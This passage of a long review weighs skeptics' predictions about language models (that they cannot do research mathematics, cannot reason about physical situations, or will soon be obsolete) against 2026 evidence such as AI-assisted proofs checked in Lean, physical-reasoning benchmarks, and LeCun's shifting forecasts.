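The model was an early internal version of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. It generated all the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, which came to 249 pages according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Finally, the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones. An author can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", but OpenAI's files contained no steps marked this way.

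OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at the prices of its existing model Sol, but that figure excludes the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many of those there were. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said they had tried other major problems without success.

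The results therefore don't give a success rate. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends fixed benchmarks, in which all the problems are listed in advance and every attempt is reported. A fixed list would also allow a fair comparison between models. Soon after the announcement, Alpöge gave OpenAI's ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having run such a comparison itself. His criticism is a reasonable objection to the idea that Astra was uniquely good, but it does little to support the claim that language models can't do serious mathematics, since models from two companies had now solved the same open problems.

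Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had worked on one of the ten problems for years. The problem is to determine how quickly the chance of winning shrinks when two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially, and the new proof shows that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that only a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. He was pleased that the proof starts where his paper stopped. He thought specialists in neighboring fields probably knew the extra techniques collectively.

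### Fluids, quantum fields and credit

By autumn, the results included problems from the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and people began to argue about who had earned the credit. One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

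In early September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a blowup for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their blowups required a smooth outside force on the fluid. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, said the two mathematicians had extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid waves that the slower flow then amplifies. Tao said the arguments contained significant AI input, although Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking them and had to publish much earlier than planned.

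The next day OpenAI announced that an internal language model had produced a blowup result for Navier–Stokes, also with an outside force. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) notes that Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of serious misconduct when he announced his result. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement started a debate about how much people and machines had each contributed, and that Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, again using a lot of AI, proved blowup without an outside force.

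*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A model that translates its English argument into Lean may end up proving the theorem a different way. The theorem is then true, but the English argument could still contain a mistake.

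In late October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero. That question was still open in late November.

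A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians examined the proof, which they described as the work of a language model. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

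These disputes affect how much the theorems show about a model's ability, but not whether the theorems are true. If a proof depends on a method that people had already brought close to success, the model may have needed less originality than the problem's fame suggests. That would make the achievement smaller, but it wouldn't make it copying, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

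### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, is about prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the distribution of the primes depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a simple estimate.

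On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of similar functions. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

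The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully checked, so the kind of difficulty that came up with Yang–Mills did not arise. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written programs checked every step. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

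Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted one some time in the 2040s, and a week before the proof it predicted 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He cautions that many forecasters on the site rarely update their numbers.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes a collaboration with Claude. Alpöge had the idea to combine two approaches that worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem. Claude then, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought one of Claude's proposals would astonish other mathematicians. An older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis relies on a tool that is hard to find for whole numbers. The new proof imitates that tool with a chain of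 operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have √*X* links.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects to people saying that AI did it alone. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the guidance. It is harder to say whether Claude could have found the proof without it. Claude had guidance in November, but it might have succeeded alone after enough attempts. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, but none was as hard as this.

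The Riemann hypothesis is also better evidence than the earlier results in one respect, because people had been naming it as a test for decades, before anyone knew whether a model could solve it. When a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems, we don't know how many others the model failed to solve, and the ten may have been unusually easy for AI.

### Whether models mainly find counterexamples

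Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) shortly after OpenAI's August announcement. He called the ten results extraordinarily impressive and said he hadn't necessarily expected to see the coloring problem solved in his lifetime. But he noticed that for almost all of the most famous problems models had solved, the solution was a counterexample. Examples include the non-sofic group and the answers to the unit-distance and Jacobian conjectures.

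He thought models could do more than find counterexamples, since they had also proved difficult theorems. At least four of OpenAI's ten results are general theorems, including one on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions.

Gowers also explains why it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is some number *N* beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. His proof could formally be described as a counterexample to the claim that no such *N* exists, but nobody would call it that, because all the work goes into proving the rule for every large odd number, and *N* only comes out at the end. Testing the theory about counterexamples therefore requires asking which part of a problem took the work.

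On that measure, most of the autumn's famous results fit the pattern. A Navier–Stokes blowup is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth. The Yang–Mills result constructs an object with certain properties, which is similar to finding a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis is the clear exception, because proving it means showing that none of infinitely many zeros is a counterexample. It was also the result that depended most visibly on a person's guidance. So the pattern may still be real for famous problems that models solve mostly by themselves, but with so few cases it could easily be chance.

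Gowers had another reason to think models were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics. Models work so much faster than people that, if they were also better at all of it, there would have been "much more of a flood of results". Two months later, OpenAI released its 377 results. These don't prove that models had overtaken people at everything, but his argument was much weaker by the end of October than in August. Gowers had expected this, and wrote that his post would soon be interesting mainly as a record of how things looked at the time.

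### Which versions have failed

The claim that a model trained only on text can't do simple arithmetic has failed. If we read *Proof or Bluff?* as describing a lasting limit and not just the models of March 2025, its claim that language models can't write rigorous proofs also failed, after about four months.

The suggestion in *GSM-Symbolic* that models can't reason logically is harder to score because Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't say what would count as logical reasoning. If it means that models can only repeat solutions from their training data, it has failed, since nobody had solved these problems before the models did. A critic can still say that the models recombine known techniques, and Yuen's remarks about quantum games partly support this, but much human research also recombines known techniques. Davis had left open whether weakness on everyday word problems would hold models back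 in pure mathematics, and the 2026 results suggest it didn't.

The claim that language models can't do research mathematics failed before the Riemann proof. The ten results from August were enough to refute it, because the model generated the arguments and people only selected the problems and helped write up the answers. A much narrower claim has held so far, that a language model can't prove something as hard as the Riemann hypothesis without an expert to guide it. The view that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers is about what these results imply for other kinds of work.

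### New concepts and human understanding

Some mathematicians think that proving theorems was never the hardest part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that the theorem he considers his second best was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and inventing definitions that made it easy to state. Other people later included those definitions in a 700-page book. If Bessis is right, a model could solve every famous problem in mathematics and still be unable to come up with such problems itself.

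The claim that models can't invent important new concepts has held so far, but it has rarely been tested seriously. Companies have mostly given their models existing problems, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a definition is fruitful. A model may also have invented such a concept already, since the Riemann proof could contain some that nobody has yet found in its 17 million lines of code. A fair test would be whether mathematicians begin to use, in their own papers, a definition that a model introduced unprompted. New definitions usually take years to be adopted, even when they come from a person.

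In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, reports a widespread view that proofs were only ever a proxy for the real goal of furthering human understanding. The proxy worked because a person who found a proof nearly always understood it. It fails if a proof can exist that nobody understands. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an argument works.

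The proofs of 2026 vary a lot in how well people understand them. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Euler proof was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean and appeared to draw on a large part of modern number theory. Yuen had a similar difficulty with a much shorter proof. He thought he could check the calculations in an afternoon but still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried that approach.

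This is a limitation of the proofs, but it doesn't show that the models are bad at mathematics. A proof can be valid even if nobody can follow it, and some human proofs have taken other mathematicians years to absorb. Alpöge expects people to simplify his proof greatly, probably very soon. If they do, and if models do much of the explaining, the objection about understanding will also start to fail.

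## The claim that language models cannot reason about physical situations

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about" what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Anyone can tell that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that a language model couldn't learn this because no text in the world explained it.

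In the same conversation, he ranked basic physics first among the problems AI researchers had to solve, and the abilities that separate people from other animals "number 634". Language models have developed in almost the opposite order, since one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before robots could do ordinary housework.

A system can be good at answering questions about physical situations in words and still be bad at judging what a video shows, predicting what will happen next, or moving a robot arm. LeCun's example was about answering in words, where language models have made the most progress.

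### The pushed table

In Situational Awareness (June 2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 had handled LeCun's case "with ease" a year after the prediction. He gave no details of a test, so the date when a model first got it right is uncertain.

A correct answer from GPT-4 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because LeCun had given the answer on a popular podcast. Transcripts of the conversation are online, so at least one text now explains what happens to the object.

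LeCun has made a similar objection. An interviewer once asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a sheet of paper flat in both hands and let go with the left. ChatGPT got this wrong, but two years later it correctly answered that the left side would drop while the right hand held the other side in place. LeCun said OpenAI might well have hired someone to write the right answer for training. He added that people can ask an essentially infinite number of such questions, and that no company can train a model on all of them.

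If he is right, models should do well on famous examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. But his original premise was also doubtful, because physics textbooks have long included friction problems such as a crate on the back of an accelerating truck. A model that has learned from those problems may be able to answer the question about the table without having seen a sentence that describes it.

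### Marcus and Davis's questions

Marcus and Davis's August 2020 test of GPT-3 is better evidence than the table because they published every answer. Marcus later listed six kinds of failure: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

In one biological question, a mother was in Barcelona when her child was born and the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 wrote that the child was born in Tokyo. In a physical question, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. GPT-3 ended a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette with someone founding the Cremation Association of North America.

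In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be difficult and dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly.

Because of that selection, the successes are more informative than the failures. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only on text, and had finished before these questions existed. When someone in a story stirred lemonade with a cookie, GPT-3 wrote that the cookie crumbled and made the drink cloudy. It also wrote that you have to move a sack of potatoes to reach the bag of flour under it. So a text-only model could already answer some questions about everyday physics, similar to LeCun's table example, 17 months before he said that no such model would learn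 it. But its answers were uneven, and one suggested drying rain-soaked flour with a fan.

*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports a June 2022 test of 80 of the questions on a newer version of GPT-3. The success rate was 50%, up from 45%, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. The answers were less bizarre, and GPT-3's solution for getting the dining table through the door was now to turn it sideways. But it did worse on some questions. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The grading was strict, and one otherwise good answer failed because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup if the restaurant had no spoons.

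GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus questions in Alexander's blog post, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on LessWrong. The questions had been online for some time by then, and readers argued about whether GPT-4 had learned the answers from the web. One objected that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's mistakes rather than the right answers, but Marcus and Davis had explained some of the right answers, including what to do with the dining table. Another reader reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well. Astral Codex Ten had made a similar check on earlier questions. These checks were small, but they make it unlikely that memorized answers explain the whole improvement.

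Marcus predicted that the general problems would remain even if models learned to answer his particular examples. He acknowledged that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make GPT-4 fail.

### New questions in words

Microsoft researchers tried to write physical problems that GPT-4 could not have read. In one, reprinted in *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models*, they asked it to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on them, which is a sensible way to spread the weight.

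A model can get a single example right by luck, so Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues used software to generate new test stories about physical and social situations. The 147 people who took the test generally did better than the four OpenAI models, especially at inferring what an object was for or what a character intended. This supports LeCun's prediction about new questions, but only for fairly weak models, which included GPT-4o and just one reasoning model, the small o3-mini.

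Stronger models also fail at a much simpler question. If you want to wash your car and the car wash is very close, should you walk or drive? You have to drive because the car needs to be there, but many models recommend walking because the distance is short. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks, 2026) reported that most of the models tested still failed, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Marcus had expected breaking GPT-4 to take more effort than this question, which is only a few sentences long.

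The models follow the usual pattern here instead of thinking about the particular situation, which is exactly what Marcus accuses them of. This is true even if one could call this a trick question, since people who ask whether to walk or drive usually have a choice. The failure fits his explanation better than LeCun's. The internet contains plenty of text about people driving their cars to car washes, so the models hardly lack the information but fail to use it.

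LeCun's claim that a language model would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table was wrong. Marcus's broader prediction, that people would keep finding simple physical questions that models get wrong, has held so far. It includes no minimum failure rate, so it could remain true even if mistakes became very rare.

### Judging what a video shows

A model answering a question about a video first has to find the relevant objects, which a written question already identifies. QuantiPhy, a benchmark described in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), tests how well models estimate sizes, speeds and distances from video. In January 2026 the models still struggled with basic estimates, such as how fast a ball was rolling across a pool table.

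Most people can make a reasonable guess at the ball's speed, according to Stanford HAI. But putting a number on a speed is a fairly specialized skill, and a person can catch a ball without knowing its speed in meters per second. A model might similarly recognize that two balls are about to collide but estimate their speeds poorly. QuantiPhy is therefore good evidence that models are bad at measuring, but weaker evidence that they don't understand what they see.

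Another benchmark, FysicsEval, gives separate scores for understanding a physical scene and predicting what will happen in it. Wizwand's *Physical Perception on FysicsEval*, a leaderboard from February 2026, lists these results among others:

| Model | Understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.9 | 40.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 60.3 | 35.3 |
| OmniFysics | 94.7 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 19.8 |

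OmniFysics scored highest on understanding with only 3 billion parameters, so a high score there doesn't seem to require a very large model. The leaderboard includes no human scores, so it can't be used to tell whether any model matched people.

LeCun's claim that adding images would not give language models a proper understanding of the physical world has held so far, but the evidence for it is modest. The models in these tests are older than the best ones of late 2026, and a model that estimates speeds badly may still understand a scene well enough to act in it.

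### Predicting what happens next

All nine models on the FysicsEval leaderboard scored much lower on prediction than on understanding, though the two scales may not be comparable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same score for understanding, but GPT-5's score for prediction was twice as high, which also suggests that prediction is a separate difficulty.

LeCun considers prediction the most important ability. He told Gamble in an interview in *AI for the Real World* that a system must predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. He made an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks reasoning largely consists of manipulating symbols.

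MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes an experiment showing that a system can make good predictions without an accurate model of the world. Researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to give driving directions in New York. The directions were almost always right, but accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. The map they reconstructed from the directions had hundreds of streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets.

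A driver with an accurate map would have taken another route. If language models learn about physical situations in the same way, they should do well in ordinary cases and fail when someone changes a detail, as they did with the car wash. However, these were small networks that had learned only one task, and another part of the experiment gives defenders some support. A network trained on random moves in the board game Othello formed a coherent model of the game, while one trained on strategic play did not. The researchers suggested that random games contain a greater variety of moves, including bad ones. Branwen had argued that variety forces a network to learn the underlying rules.

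LeCun's claim that language models are "completely incapable" of reasoning about physical situations has failed. GPT-3 predicted what the cookie would do to the lemonade, and producing a valid plan of 1,729 steps requires keeping track of what each action changes. The narrower claim that language models can't predict everyday physical events as reliably as people has held so far, though a fair test would need new scenes and human scores on the same questions.

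### Household robots and self-driving cars

LeCun also points to what machines still can't do in the real world. In a talk reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), he said that AI can pass the bar exam and write code but doesn't "really deal with the real world". He said this was why we have no domestic robots and no level-five self-driving cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could, in any conditions.

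Robot vacuum cleaners are common, so LeCun presumably meant robots that can do housework in general. If so, he was right in January 2026, and he was still making the same complaint about robots in October. Waymo's taxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are a real success for machines in the physical world. But they operate only in areas the company has chosen in advance, which makes them level four, not the level he asked for.

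Companies developed self-driving cars largely without language models, so the lack of a level-five car is weak evidence about what these models can do. The lack of a household robot is also hard to attribute to the limits of language models, because such a robot needs good hands, a reasonable price and a very low accident rate. If no method has yet produced one, that shows the problem is hard, but not that language models are the wrong way to solve it.

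Robots depend on language models more than cars do. Gamble, whose investment firm has a stake in LeCun's company, calls vision-language-action models the dominant approach in robotics. Developers typically start with a language model that can also process images and train it to produce motor commands. Gamble says the best training data come from people operating robots by remote control, which limits the supply to what a company's robots and skilled operators can produce. Gamble also says a model trained on one robot arm usually needs a lot of adaptation before it can control another.

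Neither problem comes from using language. World models may still have an advantage, because they can learn how objects move from ordinary video even though it doesn't record motor commands. Some companies combine the two approaches. Gamble reports that Generalist, a robotics company, trains on about 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks.

LeCun's former group at Meta tested his approach with V-JEPA 2. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract of the June 2025 paper describing it. The group trained the model on over a million hours of video and then on a small amount of robot data. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up objects and put them down. That is promising given so little robot data, but a million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so LeCun's method doesn't yet learn as efficiently as a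 child either.

The claim that language models can't act competently in the physical world has held so far. If a vision-language-action model eventually does housework, the two sides will probably disagree about what that proves. Defenders of language models will point out that it began as one, and LeCun could reply that it learned to act from the robot data. It would help if both sides said now whether such a robot would count against the claim.

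### Why "from text alone" is hard to test

LeCun's strictest claim is about models that learn only from text. Gemini also learned from images and might have learned about tables from pictures, so a correct answer from it can't refute that claim. A wrong answer is more informative about the broader claim, because it shows that learning from both text and images wasn't enough in that case.

A model trained only on text, such as DeepSeek-R1, would not provide a clean test, because recent text includes many answers written by other models, some of which had learned from images. Developers also pay people to write answers that correct a model's mistakes. A clean test would need a large new model trained on carefully selected text, and companies have little commercial reason to build one.

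The results from GPT-3 in 2020 are therefore still some of the best evidence, even though the model was so weak. They also bear on the prediction behind Bender and Koller's octopus story, that a system trained only on text could not give useful help in a physical situation unlike any in its training text. One of Marcus and Davis's questions involved a sack of flour in a garage, with a sparrow's nest and three eggs on top of the sack. GPT-3's suggestions were to wait until the eggs hatched or to go to the store and buy bread. Its training text almost certainly didn't include that situation, so on an ordinary reading the prediction has failed.

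Bender and Koller could answer that GPT-3 had read about flour, nests and eggs, while their octopus did not know what a bear was. A test that met this objection would need an object that no text describes. Almost no everyday object qualifies, so this stricter form of the claim cannot be scored.

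## The claim that language models would be obsolete within a few years

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that the shelf life of language models was "probably three to five years" and that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. By that estimate, language models would become obsolete between January 2028 and January 2030, so it is too early to judge the claim.

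The next sentence in the transcript is garbled: "It is not as kind of the central component of any AI system." LeCun presumably said "at least not as the central component", which makes the claim much weaker. He left that qualifier out later in the session, when someone in the audience asked about models that fake their values. He said language models are "not going to be with us five years from now" because better systems, with goals and guardrails built in, would replace them.

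### Other versions of the forecast

LeCun had said much the same in a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023. Notes on the talk, bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), record his "bold prediction" that nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive language models in five years. This version has the earliest deadline, May 2028.

During the same visit, LeCun also described a long-term use for language models, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that nobody would be using them. Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* quotes him as saying that "in the long run" people should think of them as Wikipedia, newspapers and the scientific literature combined, "but you can talk to it".

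A Newsweek interview from April 2025, reproduced in the blog post *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), reports that LeCun believes language models will be "largely obsolete within five years". In the sentence it quotes, LeCun is more cautious, saying there would be a much better paradigm "if we can make this work within three to five years", where "this" is his own research. If that research fails, he could fairly say that the condition wasn't met.

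LeCun attached no such condition in his Seoul speech that October, at least according to The Financial News' *'AI Scholar' Yann LeCun* (2025). He said language models would become obsolete within five years and that his own type of design would be mainstream by then. A month earlier, he told an audience at MIT that world models would become "the key component of future AI systems", but MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?* does not give a date by which he expected this.

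| When and where | What LeCun predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Northeastern | Nobody sensible will use autoregressive language models | May 2028 |
| January 2025, Davos | Nobody sensible will use language models, at least as the central component | January 2030 |
| April 2025, Newsweek | Language models will be largely obsolete | April 2030 |
| October 2025, Seoul | Language models will be obsolete | October 2030 |

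He sounded milder in a May 2026 Bloomberg interview, available with a transcript on Dailymotion. He said language models were useful, that there was nothing wrong with investing in them, and that they served "a completely different set of applications" from his own systems. He didn't predict that they would become obsolete. If the applications are that different, world models could succeed without taking over much of what language models do. His new forecast of three to five years was for a full version of his own technology.

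### What restarting the clock does

The Northeastern and Seoul talks were 29 months apart. The prediction in both was that language models would be obsolete within five years, so the deadline moved back by 29 months.

This can be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that something will replace language models within five years, and thinks the chance is the same every month. As long as nothing has replaced them, the forecaster can keep saying "80% within five years". But the same reasoning gave about a 68% chance of a replacement within the first three and a half years. That much time has now passed since the Northeastern talk, so a forecaster who reasoned this way in 2023 should have become less confident.

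A constant chance is also an unnatural way to think about a research program. LeCun expects a particular line of work to produce the replacement, and if that work is on schedule, the expected date should get closer.

Each forecast still counts after a later one is made. If language models are obsolete by May 2028, all four will have come true. If they become obsolete in 2029, the Northeastern forecast will have failed and the other three will have come true. Suppose LeCun repeated "within five years" every year from 2023 and language models became obsolete in 2035. His first seven forecasts would be wrong and those from 2030 onward would be right, so scoring only the most recent one would miss seven failures.

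### Three things "obsolete" could mean

Taken literally, the claim means that people will stop using language models, which will almost certainly prove false, since a few people go on using nearly every old technology. A fairer test would be whether language models account for less than, say, a tenth of the money people spend on AI in January 2030. Surveys and company accounts could settle that.

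LeCun's own plans suggest that he doesn't expect language models to disappear so completely. In July 2026 he promoted Project Tapestry, which would let countries train a shared AI model without handing over their data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he sees the project as a remedy for the lack of open Western models now that Meta's Llama is fading. Llama is a language model, so its replacement would presumably be one too, at least at first.

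On the second reading, people will still use language models, but only as a minor part of larger systems. This fits the Davos wording best. It also fits an analogy he used there, in which Broca's area, a small region of the brain, handles language while the frontal cortex does the thinking. A future assistant might use a world model to choose a plan and a language model only to put the plan into words.

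One could settle this by checking which component determines the next step in each of the ten most widely used AI products in January 2030. In today's coding agents, that component is the language model, which selects the tools and determines when the work is finished. Companies might not reveal enough about their designs for outsiders to check this, so it would help to agree in advance on what they must disclose. The test should also cover only work that language models do now. A guest from the biology company Bioptimus said in the Bloomberg interview that every company in his field uses AI models for protein design, but those models haven't replaced chatbots.

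On the third reading, LeCun meant only models that learn from text alone and write one word at a time. The leading models now also learn from images and audio, but this was hardly a bold prediction in May 2023, because OpenAI had announced two months earlier that GPT-4 could take images as input. The best models do still produce one token at a time. Checking whether they still do in May 2028 would settle this version of the claim.

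The notes on the Northeastern talk make this reading harder to apply. bitdribble writes that the key word is "auto-regressive" and that adding a planner or a chain of thought to a language model can solve the problem, but it is unclear whether this was LeCun's view or bitdribble's own. If it was LeCun's, reasoning models might count as the replacement he predicted, although most people would call them language models. He would then be right about obsolescence in a sense few defenders of language models would dispute.

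### Use so far

More than a billion people now use AI, largely through chatbots and other products built on language models. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. All of that growth came after LeCun's Davos forecast.

These figures are weak evidence about whether language models lead to human-level intelligence, because a tool can be extremely useful without being a step toward it, as spreadsheets are. LeCun has long treated usefulness and progress toward human-level intelligence as separate questions. In the 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said people could "of course" build a whole ecosystem of applications around language models, but that the models lacked components essential for human-level intelligence. The description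 of a May 2026 podcast episode, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), similarly summarizes his view that language models are useful products but a dead end. He also said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that everyone would become "a boss" managing AI agents, though today's AI would not reach human level "for quite a while".

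The prediction that language models would become obsolete is about what people use, so growing use counts against it. The more businesses build on language models, the more they would have to replace by 2030 for it to come true.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because a technology's sales can peak shortly before they collapse. Sales of photographic film peaked around 2000, and within about a decade digital cameras had taken over most of the market. But digital cameras were already on sale at the peak, so whether the comparison applies to language models depends partly on whether a similar replacement is on sale now.

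High revenue also doesn't prove that the business is sound. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and LeCun has warned of a bubble in language-model companies. The technology site TNW says the cost problem he describes is widely acknowledged, but notes that his warning also promotes his own company. If investors stopped covering the losses, prices might rise and use might fall, but language models could survive, as the web survived the collapse of many internet companies in 2000 and 2001. A decline in use for that reason still wouldn't make them obsolete in LeCun's sense, because he predicted that something better would replace them.

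### What the rivals have built

LeCun proposes replacing language models with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model converts a video into an abstract summary that omits unpredictable details, then predicts the summary of what comes next. If the video shows a room full of people, the summary might record where they are sitting but not their hairstyles.

This makes training difficult, because the easiest way to make a summary predictable is to give every video the same one. The model then predicts perfectly but has learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. In his slides for the April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) lists several ways to prevent it, including training methods that force the summaries to carry as much information as possible. He also notes that a Google Scholar search for JEPA finds more than 1,300 papers. That shows considerable interest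 among researchers, but a paper can mention JEPA without finding that it works.

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is trying to turn this research into products. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's aim but found current models brittle. LeCun said in July, according to French Tech Journal, that the company's models could already detect physically impossible events in videos. He expects to sell mainly to industry, for uses such as running power plants and making medicines.

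AMI Labs had not announced a product by September. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article, reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, described a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. It is less than a year old and may have good reasons for secrecy, so the lack of a product is only weak evidence against its approach. It does mean that no JEPA product is yet taking customers from language models.

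World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is further along. It already offers Marble, which creates three-dimensional scenes that people can explore. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a new model, announced in September, that can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs or generate up to a minute of video. Users have to request early access.

Even if Atlas succeeds, it won't clearly support LeCun's view. World Labs calls it an autoregressive model, and it generates images and video, but LeCun said in July that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". If models like Atlas replaced language models, he would be right that language models would become obsolete, but wrong about what kind of model would replace them.

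LeCun's latest timetable also makes his first deadline look unlikely. In the Bloomberg interview, he expected practical results with a few industrial partners within about a year. He expected a system for the general public, perhaps one that controls household robots, in three to five years, or between May 2029 and May 2031. The deadline for the Northeastern forecast is a year before that period begins, and the deadline for the Davos forecast is only eight months into it.

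Another company could get there sooner, and ChatGPT's growth shows how fast people will adopt a product they like. But to make language models obsolete, a rival would have to be better at the writing, programming and question-answering that people use them for now. Detecting impossible events in videos or generating three-dimensional scenes doesn't make a system better at those tasks.

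## What scaling pretraining alone was expected to achieve, and what it achieved

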